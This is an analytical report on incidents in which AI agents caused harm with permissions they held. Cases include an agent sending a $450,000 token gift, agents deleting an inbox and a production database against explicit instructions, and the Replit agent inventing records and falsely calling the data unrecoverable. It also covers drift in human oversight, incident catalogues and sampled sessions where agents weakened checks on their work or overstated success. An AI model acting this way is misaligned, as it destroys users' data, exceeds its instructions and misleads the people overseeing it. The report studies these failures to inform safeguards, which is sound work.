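Wang and colleagues count a wrong amount or unit as a kind of wrong target. Their examples include Lobstar Wilde, an OpenClaw agent belonging to OpenAI employee Nik Pash. Pash gave it a wallet with $50,000 in cryptocurrency and an account on X. Strangers then created a token in the agent's name and put 5% of the supply in its wallet. The agent began routinely buying a few hundred dollars' worth of the token and sending it to people who begged online.

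Pash, writing as pashpashpash, published a technical account in *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*. A tool name of more than 200 characters had made the agent's session impossible to load, so he started a new one and told the agent to catch up from the old conversations. The agent resumed the begging routine, but without the information that the wallet already held the strangers' gift. When someone asked for about $320 to treat an uncle's tetanus, the agent bought about $300 worth of tokens. It checked the balance only afterwards, treated all 52 million tokens as its purchase and sent them.

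The value of the transferred tokens is uncertain. The OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026) gives $441,000, Pash roughly $450,000 and the news site ForkLog about $250,000. A twentieth of all the tokens has no firm price because selling that many would lower it. The accounts also disagree about the error. The OECD entry attributes it to a misread request, while Wang and colleagues refer to an amount in the wrong unit. Pash says the agent was roughly right about how much it meant to send but wrong about what it had bought. His account is the most detailed and seems the most likely, though he had a reason to emphasize the software bug rather than his own decision to hand over the wallet.

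The permission to spend from the wallet covered $50,000 when Pash granted it and several times as much once the gift arrived, although nobody had changed the permission. It allowed the agent to send the full balance just as it allowed sending $300, and nobody could reverse the transfer. The person who asked for money had apparently invented the story about the uncle but requested only the $300, and Pash found no prompt injection or other exploit.

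### The lost instruction: Summer Yue's inbox

Yue's instruction to suggest deletions without carrying them out existed only in her conversation with the agent. The mailbox credential allowed deletion, so only the instruction prevented the agent from deleting her email. According to Pash, OpenClaw prompts the agent to save anything important to disk before it compacts a conversation. In Yue's case, that step either failed or did not preserve the instruction. The agent deleted more than 200 emails, according to Wang and colleagues.

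Saltzer and Schroeder use the term "prescript" for a rule that somebody must follow before getting access, so that a person can judge whether the access is needed. Yue's instruction was in substance a prescript, but no mechanism outside the model enforced it. Least privilege would have worked well here, because suggesting deletions requires only permission to read. With a read-only credential, the agent could not have deleted anything, even after losing the instruction. Yue could have granted permission to delete after approving the list.

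ICAEW's *AI agents behaving badly* (2026) reports that she later called it a "rookie mistake". But she could hardly have foreseen the problem from her test on a smaller inbox.

### Accumulation

Yue's case also shows how small actions add up. Deleting one old email rarely matters, but the agent kept deleting them in bulk. Willison describes screenshots in which a comment in the agent's commands read "Keep looping until we clear everything old".

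Huang also interprets the Replit incident as the result of many operations, each plausible by itself, none of which triggered a hard stop. Jason Lemkin, an entrepreneur, had spent eight days building software with Replit's agent on top of a contacts database. On the ninth day, the agent deleted 1,206 executive records, invented 4,000 user records and wrongly told him that the data could not be recovered.

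That describes the nine days better than the deletion. Destroying production records during a code freeze is serious on its own, and a confirmation step for destructive commands could have caught it. In the refund case, nothing about any single $49 payment would justify stopping it. The case of Yue's inbox is closer to the refunds, although even the first deletion there went against her instruction.

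### Task, operation and outcome

Huang's three levels of authorisation help to show where the permission in each case ended.

| Case | Task authorised | Operation allowed | Outcome nobody authorised |
|---|---|---|---|
| DataTalks.Club | Delete the duplicates | Destroy everything in the state file | Course platform and snapshots gone |
| Lobstar Wilde | Do as it liked with the wallet | Transfer tokens | Entire gift sent to a stranger |
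| Yue's inbox | Suggest what to delete | Delete emails | More than 200 emails deleted |
| Replit | Build software on a contacts database | Change the database | 1,206 records deleted |
| Refund example | Refund lost parcels | Refund up to $50 | $14,700 paid in error |

The DataTalks.Club case partly supports Huang's objection to approving one operation at a time. Grigorev saw the operation, thought it sensible and let it run, believing it would remove only duplicates. But he mainly lacked information about what the command would remove, which Terraform can list beforehand. He now reads that list and runs the commands himself. Approving an operation can amount to approving its outcome if the person sees what it will do in the current state.

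Stating the outcome clearly is not enough either. Huang thinks Yue, unlike Lemkin, properly specified the result she wanted, but her request failed because the software did not treat it as lasting. In Huang's view, frameworks such as Singapore's have not solved how to detect when individually permissible operations are heading towards a result that no person authorised.

Schneider's work suggests that a monitor could solve part of that problem. A monitor can enforce "the production database must continue to exist", which is a safety property, if it can tell what a command will delete before the command runs. "The inbox ends up tidy" is not a safety property, because an untidy inbox can always be tidied later. Authorising outcomes is therefore most practical for things that must not be lost, and somebody has to specify those things beforehand.

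## How organisations drift toward failure

The safeguards around an agent rarely stay the same. A team that begins by reading every command may stop after a few uneventful months, or replace a narrow credential that kept interrupting work with a wider one. An organisation drifts when its normal practice gradually moves toward the edge of safe operation. The idea comes from research on ferries, reactors and spacecraft. The researchers who developed it disagree about how drift happens and whether anyone can prevent the accidents it leads to.

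### Perrow's normal accidents

The oldest of the main accounts explains failure without drift. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some systems will have serious accidents however carefully people run them. Their interactions are complex, meaning that parts affect one another in ways nobody planned and operators cannot see at the time. They are also tightly coupled, meaning that events follow one another too quickly, and with too little slack, for anyone to step in. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a relief valve stuck open and contradictory instrument readings led the operators to misjudge the state of the reactor. Perrow, who advised giving up nuclear power, thought no organisation could manage such a system well, because unexpected interactions require operators who are free to improvise, while tight coupling requires strict central control.

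The PocketOS deletion had both properties. A token for web domains could also delete storage, and nobody had time to step in. But Railway later loosened the coupling by delaying deletions made through its API. Software is often much easier to slow down than a reactor, so Perrow's pessimism seems less justified for agents. However, a delay helps only if somebody notices the mistake in time.

### Rasmussen's three boundaries

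Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, explains how an organisation can move toward an accident while everyone in it works normally. He pictures the possible ways of working as a space with three boundaries: economic failure, unacceptable workload and unsafe work. Managers push people away from economic failure by asking for efficiency. Workers move away from unacceptable workload by finding easier ways to do the job, and the ordinary variation in how they work gives them many chances to find some. Both pressures lead toward the boundary of unsafe work.

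People notice cost and workload every day, but they often can't tell how close they are to an accident. Hazardous systems usually have several layers of defence, so the loss of one has no visible effect. How far one person can safely go also depends on which defences other people have already weakened. Rasmussen's example is the ferry that capsized at Zeebrugge in 1987. His diagram of the accident includes decisions about the ship's design, loading, passenger numbers, schedule and berths. Different parts of the organisation made these decisions, each trying to keep costs down, and none could see how they all fitted together. Once enough defences have gone, an ordinary variation in somebody's behaviour can trigger an accident. Rasmussen thinks that if an extra precaution had blocked that trigger, something else would very likely have set off the accident.

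In a hypothetical example of how this could happen with agents, a team gives a coding agent 1,000 tasks a year on live systems. The agent attempts something disastrous in one task out of 1,000. A confirmation prompt catches half of those attempts, and a second reviewer catches 80% of the rest. The agent's credential gives it broad access because a narrower one would have taken an afternoon to configure. After some months without an incident, the team turns off the confirmation prompts because they slow down its work. Later it drops the second reviewer, who has never rejected anything.

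| Safeguards in place | Average time between disasters | Chance of six months without one |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmation and second reviewer | 10 years | 95% |
| Second reviewer only | 5 years | 90% |
| Neither | 1 year | 61% |

Even with both safeguards gone, the team will probably go six months without an incident, so the faster way of working will look like a success. The calculation also overstates how safe the original arrangement was, because it assumes that the two safeguards work independently. Each person may check less carefully if they know someone else will check too.

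### Vaughan, Snook and Dekker

The sociologist Diane Vaughan used the Challenger disaster to study how a known risk comes to look acceptable. The space shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch in January 1986, killing all seven astronauts. Engineers had documented for years that the O-rings sealing the booster rockets were eroding, but each safe flight made the damage seem a little more normal. The night before the launch, engineers from the contractor Morton Thiokol warned that the seals could fail in the cold, but by then the people who wanted to wait had to prove that launching was unsafe. Vaughan called this process the normalisation of deviance. It can happen without anyone hiding a problem or knowingly risking lives, and the managers who approved the launch sincerely believed it was safe.

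*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) draws four mechanisms from this research: pressure to produce, reassurance from past success, an organisational structure that keeps warnings from the people who could act on them, and oversight that gradually loses its independence. The paper applies these to companies that develop AI models, but deployers can have the same problems. For example, a developer who clicks "don't ask again" changes a setting on one laptop, and the security team may never hear about it.

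Barkett and colleagues call it logically invalid to treat the absence of disaster as evidence of safety. That seems too strong. Past success is evidence, but weak evidence when the harm is rare and severe. If an agent completes $n$ independent sessions without a disaster, the highest disaster rate $p$ that is still plausible at the usual 95% level is given by

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

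After 750 clean sessions, the true rate could still be as high as 0.4%. For a company running 10,000 sessions a year, that would mean 40 disasters a year. This estimate also holds only if later sessions resemble earlier ones. Summer Yue's weeks of success came from a test inbox much smaller than her real one.

Scott Snook, a US Army officer, was more interested in how local habits move away from a central plan. In *Friendly Fire* (2000), he studied how two American fighter jets shot down two American helicopters over northern Iraq in 1994, killing 26 people. Maritime Safety Innovation Lab's *The Anatomy of Drift* summarises his "practical drift" as an uncoupling, in which local units adapt the rules to their own circumstances. Each unit's habits work well enough until the units have to rely on one another. Problems then arise because each unit assumes the others still follow the plan. Something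 similar could happen if an infrastructure team grants an AI agent a wide role, expecting engineers to approve every command, when the engineers have stopped reading the commands.

Sidney Dekker's *Drift into Failure* (2011) brings these ideas together and lists five features of drift:

- Organisations compete for scarce resources.
- They depart from earlier norms in small steps.
- Small differences in starting conditions can have large effects later.
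- The technology behaves in ways its makers did not foresee.
- Regulators, safety departments and other protective bodies end up contributing to the drift.

One of Dekker's cases is the Alaska Airlines crash of 2000, which killed 88 people. In 1985, the airline lubricated a critical screw in the tail about every 700 flight hours. By 1996, it had lengthened the interval in several steps to about 2,550 hours, with the regulator's acceptance. For agents, the early decision to let an agent use its user's permissions may be an important starting condition, because later habits build on it.

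### Work as imagined and work as done

Resilience engineering, a branch of safety science that David Woods, Erik Hollnagel and others developed in the 2000s, distinguishes work as imagined by managers and rule-writers from work as done. The gap is often useful, because no procedure covers everything and people keep a system running by adjusting to what the procedure left out. Rasmussen had similarly observed that civil servants can go on strike simply by following all the rules. The adjustments that sometimes contribute to an accident usually make the work succeed, so finding a broken rule afterwards explains little.

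A developer using a coding agent might be expected to study each command before approving it (work as imagined), but in practice might approve the fortieth prompt of the day while reading email (work as done).

### The disagreement about prevention

Perrow thought the only way to prevent accidents in some systems was to do without those systems. Researchers who studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control answered that some organisations run dangerous operations for years with very few accidents. A World Bank workshop in 1989 described these "high reliability organizations" as having adapted to work efficiently and safely close to the boundary, while many other industries were failing to keep up with their own technology. The two sides are partly addressing different questions, since Perrow asks whether a system will ever have a major accident and his critics ask how often it has one.

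Rasmussen expected wider safety margins to disappoint, because people adapt to them and use them up, and he thought safety campaigns work only while somebody keeps up the pressure. He was more hopeful about making the boundary visible, so that people can learn to work near it. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners decide on agents' permissions, similarly suggests that permission prompts could show whether an action is recoverable.

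Vaughan's findings are less encouraging, because NASA's own safety procedures helped make the damage look acceptable. Barkett and colleagues conclude that adding rules is unlikely to be enough and want safety staff who don't report to managers with deadlines. Woods and Hollnagel expect surprises whatever anyone does, so they want organisations to keep some spare capacity to respond. The off-site backups that saved PocketOS's data were spare capacity of this kind.

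### The Kiro outage

The AWS outage of December 2025 followed Kiro's decision to delete and recreate a live environment, and it has most of the elements of drift. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises the Financial Times report, which relied on four people familiar with the matter. According to the newspaper, AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the engineer and gave them the same permissions. Such changes normally require a second person's approval, but the engineers did not need it in this case. A senior employee told the newspaper that engineers had let an agent resolve a problem without intervention, and called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

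Amazon was also encouraging its staff to use Kiro, which it had launched in July 2025. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* reports that Amazon's leadership set a goal of 80% weekly use and closely tracked adoption. Such a goal can encourage engineers to skip reviews without requiring it, because it rewards them for using the agent, and waiting for a colleague makes the agent less convenient to use.

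Amazon blamed user error and called the involvement of AI tools a coincidence. It said the disruption affected one service in one of its 39 regions and prompted no customer inquiries. It also told The Stack that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, which describes work as imagined. The default is not evidence of how the engineers had configured Kiro or whether they read its requests. In the same statement, Amazon said that the engineer's role had "broader permissions than expected", which means the actual permissions had come to differ from what people at Amazon believed they were.

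Rasmussen's theory supports Amazon's point that the same thing could have happened with another tool, but it gives less support to "user error" as an explanation. Rasmussen argues that investigators can nearly always find somebody who broke a rule by following established practice, and that it is more useful to ask what shaped the practice.

The newspaper also reported an incident involving another Amazon tool, Q Developer. Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". A spokesperson then told GeekWire that the event had happened elsewhere in Amazon, so the denial seems to be about which division was involved.

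If a second approval was already normal before AWS made peer review mandatory, either the engineers skipped it or the overly broad role let them bypass it. Either way, nothing enforced the rule. The Stack notes that Amazon did not say who counts as a peer, or whether the new requirement covers access by agents. The new reviewers will face the same pressures as the old ones, because on most days skipping a review has no visible effect.

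A further dispute followed in March 2026, after outages on Amazon's shopping site. Fortune reports that internal documents originally cited "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents", and that the reference was removed from a document before the meeting called to discuss it. The deletion could have been an honest correction, or it could have kept a warning from the people who needed it. Amazon maintains that only one of the incidents involved AI tools, that AI did not cause it, and that its systems let a user error have a broader impact than it should have.

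Drift is harder to establish at AWS. Drift is a change over time, and the public accounts of the December outage mostly describe a single event. To show drift, an investigator would need records of how often engineers had skipped the second approval in the preceding months and when the role acquired its extra permissions. The internal postmortem that the Financial Times mentions may contain such records, but according to The Stack only about one full AWS postmortem a year becomes public. On the known facts, a single configuration mistake explains the outage about as well as drift does.

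### What users approve

Agent makers are better placed to measure drift, because they can see how people's settings change. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accept 93% of permission prompts. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97% in August. The two figures may not be comparable. A high approval rate is not alarming by itself, because most prompts concern harmless commands.

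Users can write an allow-rule, which stops the agent from asking before it runs a certain kind of command. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written one for shell commands. A rule that allows Python lets the agent do almost anything the user can do on the machine. About 43% of users had a rule of this sort, and another 5% allowed every shell command outright. The share of users with allow-rules was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypasses permission prompts. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), always-allow settings reduce fatigue but silently widen what the user is trusting.

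People also approve more as they gain experience. In a study that Anthropic published in February 2026, covered by The Decoder, new users let the agent run with full auto-approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with roughly 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in 9% of turns compared with 5%, so what looks like drift may be a switch from approving single steps to supervising the work as a whole. People who like to leave an agent alone may also be more likely to keep using it.

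Anthropic's controlled experiment gives clearer evidence that attention declines. The company hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what behaviour it was measuring. In each session, it replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which 143 testers (13.6%) refused. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so developers may do better on systems they care about. Some of the decline could also be due to fast clickers reaching their fiftieth prompt sooner.

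Laziness alone doesn't explain these habits. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents, compared with 3% of its individual permission requests, perhaps because a plan gives them something they can judge. *Let the Agent Do It?* warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust. A tool that learns from past approvals which permissions to grant could therefore keep granting permissions that someone approved only because they were tired.

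Whether switching off confirmations makes an accident more likely depends on what replaces them. Anthropic's automated check, the default for most of its individual and team plans, blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the same experiment. But Anthropic has a commercial interest in fewer interruptions, and it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

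### Automation that is strong, silent and wrong

Someone who has stopped checking each step needs another way to find out that the agent has made a mistake. *Wrong, Strong, and Silent* (Dekker and Woods, 2024) returns to an old warning about literal-minded machines, which can't detect whether their model of the world matches the world they are in. Such a machine does what would be right if its model were accurate, and may do damage because the model is wrong. It is strong if people have given it a lot of authority, and silent if they can't easily see what it is doing or about to do.

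Their main case is the Boeing 737 MAX, whose two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. Software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down because a faulty sensor indicated the nose was too high. Before the first crash, the pilots did not know the software existed. Some people still maintained that the automation had not failed, by counting only the control software as "the automation" and leaving out the sensor, the alerts and the pilots' means of stopping it. Amazon's distinction between user error and AI error depends on a similarly narrow definition that leaves out the role that gave Kiro its permissions.

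The DataTalks.Club deletion fits the description well, because the command would have been reasonable if the state file had listed only the duplicates. Yue's agent was strong and wrong but not silent, since she watched it delete her email. She had trouble stopping it, and Dekker and Woods treat difficulty in directing automation as a separate weakness.

Woods (2025), in *Risks Out-of-Control*, applies the argument to AI agents and describes the current course as "racing toward safety and systems engineering malpractice". He proposes displays that show what software agents will do next, and tests of how well people and agents coordinate when something disrupts their work. He also draws on a re-analysis of 18 aviation incidents and accidents. One of its themes was that people need new kinds of information when they monitor automation that is itself monitoring other automation. Users of an automatic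 permission check are in the same position, because the check is automation that monitors the agent.

### Whether drift predicts accidents

The classic studies started from a disaster and worked backwards. Barkett and colleagues say that they chose their cases for the quality of the records, and that the cases show how the mechanisms operate but not how often they end in failure. They also cite a review of 33 studies that found these mechanisms in every industry it examined, from oil and gas to health care. But if the mechanisms are present nearly everywhere, finding them in one company is weak evidence that it will have an accident. It is also hard to think of an accident that could not be described in the theory's terms afterwards. Perrow explained Three Mile Island by complexity and coupling, while Barkett and colleagues explain it by a culture of informal workarounds and call the two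 readings complementary.

Damage reports for agents have a similar limitation. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that users had switched on auto-approval in 80 of them, or 28%. By comparison, 25% of Claude Code's interactive sessions start in bypass mode. The two figures come from different sets of users, so the comparison is rough, but it gives no clear sign that auto-approval is more common in damage reports than in ordinary use. In 31 reports, some of them apparently among the 80, a person had approved a prompt that did not make the command's effects clear.

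Krasnovsky (2026), in *Toward Operationalizing Rasmussen in Evolving Software Systems*, tries to measure drift before anything goes wrong. The test system retries failed requests, which rescues some of them but adds work. If $F$ is the number of first attempts and $R$ the number of repeated ones, the retry share is $r = R/(F+R)$. With an upper limit of $\rho$, the remaining margin $m$ and its change over time are

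$$m = \rho - r, \qquad \Delta m = \Delta \rho - \Delta r$$

The second equation separates a change in the system's behaviour from a change in the limit. In two test runs, the retry share was 16.67% against a limit of 50%, so both had the same margin. But the share had just fallen in one run and risen in the other, which a single reading would not have shown.

A deployer could do the same with the share of production changes that an agent makes without human review. If the share rose from 10% to 30% over six months, the deployer would know that its practice was changing, even if nothing had broken, but not how high the share could safely go. Krasnovsky chose the retry limits and has not yet connected them to actual failures or validated the projections as forecasts. No one appears to have published a proper test for agents, which would record such measures at many similar companies and then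 compare the companies' later incidents.

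## What incident catalogues record and miss

Testing whether drift predicts accidents would require a reliable list of accidents involving agents, which nobody has. Researchers compile catalogues from news stories, company statements and security reports. These are good evidence of how agents cause harm, but a poor basis for estimating how often it happens.

### From a news story to a record

The AI Incident Database, the oldest of the four catalogues discussed here, covers AI of every kind, from deepfakes to driverless taxis. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm implicating an AI system. Editors ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the system. They do not rule on the truth of every allegation, so many incident titles contain "reportedly" or "allegedly".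 The payroll deletion would qualify if somebody reported it publicly.

In *The Agent Incident Registry*, Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) admit only events with a mechanism typical of agents, such as tool use or delegated authority, and require a supporting quotation from a source they could open. But they also include security flaws that nobody has exploited and failures of physical machines that act autonomously. They mark harm as realised only if a real party suffered a consequence.

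Wang and colleagues built a third catalogue, ROGUE-AI, to find incidents they could replicate. They checked 253 incident records against the most detailed source available for each. They corrected 76 records, found 2 that the sources contradicted and could not confirm 7. Of the remaining 244 incidents, 199 were eligible, mainly because an action the agent chose had caused the harm or let an attack succeed.

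METR lists incidents in which agents knowingly go too far. Its *Progress Report* (2026) gives breaking out of sandboxes and circumventing safeguards as examples. Of the 44 incidents, 18 come from METR's own evaluations, 24 from public documents and 2 from companies that shared them anonymously.

Several reports often describe the same event. Kumar and colleagues started with 602 candidates and merged 115 duplicates, leaving 487 records. The AI Incident Database held 6,173 reports in May 2026, roughly four per incident (McGregor, 2026, *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*). A later lawsuit or apology normally adds a report to an existing incident. Merging keeps famous cases from counting many times, but it also means a lost photo folder counts as much as a campaign with thousands of victims.

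| Catalogue | What qualifies | Size | Who assigns the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Alleged harm or near harm involving any AI system | Incident numbers above 1,800 | Human editors |
| Agent Incident Registry | Agent-related harms, flaws and demonstrations from 2022 to September 2026 | 487 records | One curator, with a second person checking |
| ROGUE-AI | Harm or a successful attack through an agent's action, from 2025 to October 2026 | 199 eligible incidents | Two language models, with a third settling disagreements |
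| METR's list | Agents acting clearly against their users' intentions | 44 incidents | A language model scores severity |

### What the labels leave out

When a report names several causes, Wang and colleagues record the one closest to the agent's decision. Deleting the wrong database therefore counts as "wrong target" even if the person's instructions were unclear. This suits their purpose, which is to recreate the decision in an experiment. But none of their nine labels covers pressure to work faster or a missing backup, so the labels would show little drift, however common it was.

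The AI Incident Database names an alleged developer and an alleged deployer for each incident, but it assigns these roles inconsistently. Jason Lemkin and Alexey Grigorev each used another company's agent on their own project. In the deletion of Lemkin's database, the page of agent cases, *AI agent systems*, lists Replit as both developer and deployer and Lemkin only as a harmed party. In the DataTalks.Club case, it lists Grigorev as the deployer. The incident database has no field for service providers, so Amazon's cloud appears under "implicated systems". Atherton and McGregor warn editors that being implicated does not mean being responsible, and the role labels warrant the same caution.

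The Agent Incident Registry has a field for the access an agent's tools gave it, but this field is "unknown" in all 487 records. For 390 records, the sources also contain no information about how any safeguards performed. It is therefore impossible to tell from the registry how many incidents were technically permitted. One category covers agents using a legitimate tool unsafely within their privileges, but Kumar and colleagues assigned the categories partly by automatic rules and advise against using them to measure how common anything is.

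### Harm in use and harm in demonstrations

The most important ROGUE-AI finding for permitted actions is that 62 of the 72 incidents with harm in actual use had no attacker. Data loss was the most common harm among the 72, with 32 incidents, followed by data disclosure and containment breaches, with 10 each.

Security researchers mostly demonstrate prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. Wang and colleagues list 89 attacks that researchers carried out on products already on sale, and 76 of them were prompt injection. The attacks usually exposed data. Only 2 of the 72 incidents that caused real harm were prompt injection.

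The contrast is probably real, but the catalogue may exaggerate it. A company notices a deleted database within hours but may never notice that somebody copied its data. Researchers also demonstrate attacks partly so that companies can fix the flaw before anyone is harmed. A low count of real prompt-injection harm could therefore reflect successful prevention, undetected theft or a threat that was always small.

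Labelling errors are unlikely to overturn the finding. When another language model relabelled the 72 incidents, its labels for whether there had been an attacker matched the originals in 66. Even if the other six had all been wrongly counted as having no attacker, 56 incidents would remain in that group.

The choice of incidents matters more. The Agent Incident Registry contains 92 safety failures without an adversary, and 87 of them caused real harm. These include failures of physical machines and cases in which a person acted on an AI's output. Among records in which a generative AI agent itself acted, 38 failures had no adversary, and 34 of those caused real harm. Those 34 are 42% of the 81 harmful incidents in this group, compared with 86% in ROGUE-AI.

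A likely reason for the gap is that Wang and colleagues exclude incidents in which the agent's owner was malicious, and count attack campaigns from threat reports separately. Their figure applies to a business worried about its own agents, because that business isn't planning to attack anyone. It doesn't show that 86% of all harm done with agents is accidental.

### Why the counts give no failure rate

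Let $N$ be the number of agent sessions in some period, $h$ the share of sessions that cause harm, and $q$ the share of those harms that become public and enter the catalogue. The expected number of records is

$$C = N \times h \times q$$

A catalogue gives the number of recorded harms, but a buyer choosing an agent wants to know how often each agent causes harm per session. Suppose people run agent A for 10 million sessions and agent B for 100,000. A causes harm once in 100,000 sessions and B once in 10,000, and a fifth of the harms enter a catalogue. A will have 20 records and B only 2, although B causes harm ten times as often per session.

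The same problem affects trends. ROGUE-AI lists 13 incidents without an attacker from 2025 and 77 from the first ten months of 2026, about seven times as many per month. People may have used agents much more, agents may have caused harm more often, or journalists and companies may have reported more of it. Wider use surely accounts for some of the increase, but the catalogue cannot show how much.

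Every catalogue depends on which incidents become public. Of the 44 incidents on METR's list, 21 come from Anthropic's safety reports on its models. That partly reflects how much Anthropic discloses, and a company that published nothing could behave worse and have no entries. METR says it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies kept private or failed to notice. The largest source in the Agent Incident Registry is one security researcher's website. Among records of generative agents that acted, excluding that website raises the share with realised harm from 24% to 31%.

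Editors' interests also affect which incidents are recorded. Atherton (2026) explains in *AI Incident Roundup* that a cluster of incidents from Kosovo entered the AI Incident Database because he had deliberately searched the country's older news coverage. The same update added the incident involving Summer Yue's inbox, months after it happened. News articles still cite counts from this database as evidence about AI. Booth's (2026) TIME article on how AI's potential for harm had become clearer cited a 50% annual rise in reports of AI incidents from 2022 to 2024.

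Comparisons within a catalogue can also mislead. In the Agent Incident Registry, 54% of the records for fully autonomous agents involve real harm, compared with 8% for assistants that do little on their own. Most of the assistant records are flaws that researchers found and reported before anyone was hurt, so the gap does not mean that autonomy makes harm about seven times as likely. When only attacks seen in actual use and failures without an adversary are counted, 30 of 33 records for fully autonomous agents involve real harm, as do 6 of 7 for assistants. These records cannot show that autonomy is dangerous, though it may well be.

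Kumar and colleagues make most of these points themselves and decline to estimate any failure rate. Their employer sells security products for agents, a conflict of interest they disclose.

### The Swedish television season

A reported agent may not have been involved. On 14 October 2026, the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet reported that an AI agent had deleted the finished second season of *The Challenge Sverige*, a reality show due to start on 22 November. Its sources claimed that the production company, Mastiff, had given the agent access to the server holding the edited episodes. Örn (2026), in *TV4 skjuter upp premiär*, stated the agent's role as fact in the headline but attributed it to the newspaper's sources in the text. Euronews (2026) phrased its headline as a question, *Did an AI agent delete an entire season of a Swedish reality show?*

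The broadcaster, TV4, confirmed a "technical breakdown". Its programme director, Mia Lindqvist, then denied that an AI agent had acted independently and blamed human error. In *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show*, Landymore (2026) objected that this explanation did not rule out AI involvement. The objection was reasonable at the time, because "human error" could also describe an employee giving an agent a careless instruction.

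Five days after the first story, *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026) reported that TV4's investigation had found human error and no AI involvement. The raw footage still existed, but the backup had failed, so the editors had to redo the edit and the premiere moved to 2027.

TV4's account seems more likely because it rests on an investigation and a named official, while the original claim came from unnamed sources. It is not conclusive, since neither company appears to have published logs. Wang and colleagues left the incident out of their verified cases because it conflicted with its sources. If they had relied on the first headlines, they would have counted another data loss with no attacker, the kind of incident their main finding is about. Of their 199 eligible incidents, 29 still rest on news reports alone.

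A company may also record harm done by an agent as ordinary human error, because logs usually list an agent's commands under its user's name. Amazon publicly called the Kiro outage "user error", and it entered the catalogues as an agent incident only because employees had talked to a newspaper. Nobody knows how many similar cases never became public.

### Samples of sessions

A sample of agent sessions can show how often misconduct occurs, which a catalogue can't do because it doesn't record the total number of sessions. Language models reviewed 8,600 real coding sessions and found severe cases of an agent weakening a check on its work in about 2% of them, and severe cases of an agent overstating its success in a similar share.

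These are proper rates, but only for that set of sessions. One user accounted for almost half of the severe cases of weakened checks, possibly because that user's unusually detailed review rules gave the agent more rules to break. The judges were also looking for misconduct rather than damage, so they would not have counted an agent that deleted the wrong folder while following instructions and reported it honestly.

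Measuring how often rare disasters happen requires much larger samples. By the $3/n$ rule from the discussion of drift, 8,600 sessions without a lost database would show only that the true rate was probably below about 1 in 2,900. A company running 100,000 sessions a year could still lose about 34 databases. Catalogues therefore help identify which rare disasters can happen, while samples help measure common misbehaviour. Agent makers can best combine the two, because they know how many sessions they serve and could ask customers to report losses.

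### What companies must report

Laws that require incident reports could reduce the dependence on publicity, but the new AI laws mostly don't cover ordinary harm from permitted actions. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful AI models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state, normally within 15 days. These include deaths or injuries from a loss of control over a model, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially raises such a risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The PocketOS deletion fits none of these categories. SB 53 would also have placed no duty on Cursor as the agent's maker, Railway as the service provider, or PocketOS as the deployer.

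New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours, but it too covers only large model developers and similarly severe incidents, so it would miss the same cases.

The EU AI Act defines a "serious incident" broadly, to include death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of obligations that protect fundamental rights. Providers of high-risk AI systems, which include tools for screening job applicants, have the main duty to report. Once the high-risk rules apply, a provider would have to report a recruitment agent that unlawfully rejected women, even if every rejection was within the agent's permissions.

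A general coding agent is usually not a high-risk system. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents. That duty could apply to Anthropic when Cursor deletes data, depending on whether the loss amounts to serious harm to property and how closely the harm is linked to the model. PocketOS got its data back, so its case would probably not qualify.

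Older law covers some of these harms more directly. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, accidentally destroying personal data can be a breach. The organisation in charge of the data must report a breach to the authorities within 72 hours unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights at risk. If the payroll firm were in the EU, it would probably have to report the lost folder, whether an agent or an employee had deleted it. The authority would not normally publish that report, so the deletion might still not appear in any catalogue.

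## Controlled replications of real incidents

A catalogue can record what people blamed for an incident, but not whether the harm would have happened without it. An experiment can test this by running agents in two versions of the same situation, one with the suspected cause and one without. Wang and colleagues did this for 96 incidents from their ROGUE-AI catalogue. Their main example is the deletion of Jason Lemkin's database in July 2025.

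### The Replit deletion

Lemkin was building an app for his company, SaaStr, using Replit, a service whose agent writes and runs software from requests in ordinary language. Replit also supplied the app's database, so it was both the agent's maker and the service provider. According to SaaStr, Lemkin declared a code freeze and gave the agent eleven warnings in capital letters, but the agent kept changing the code and deleted the production database.

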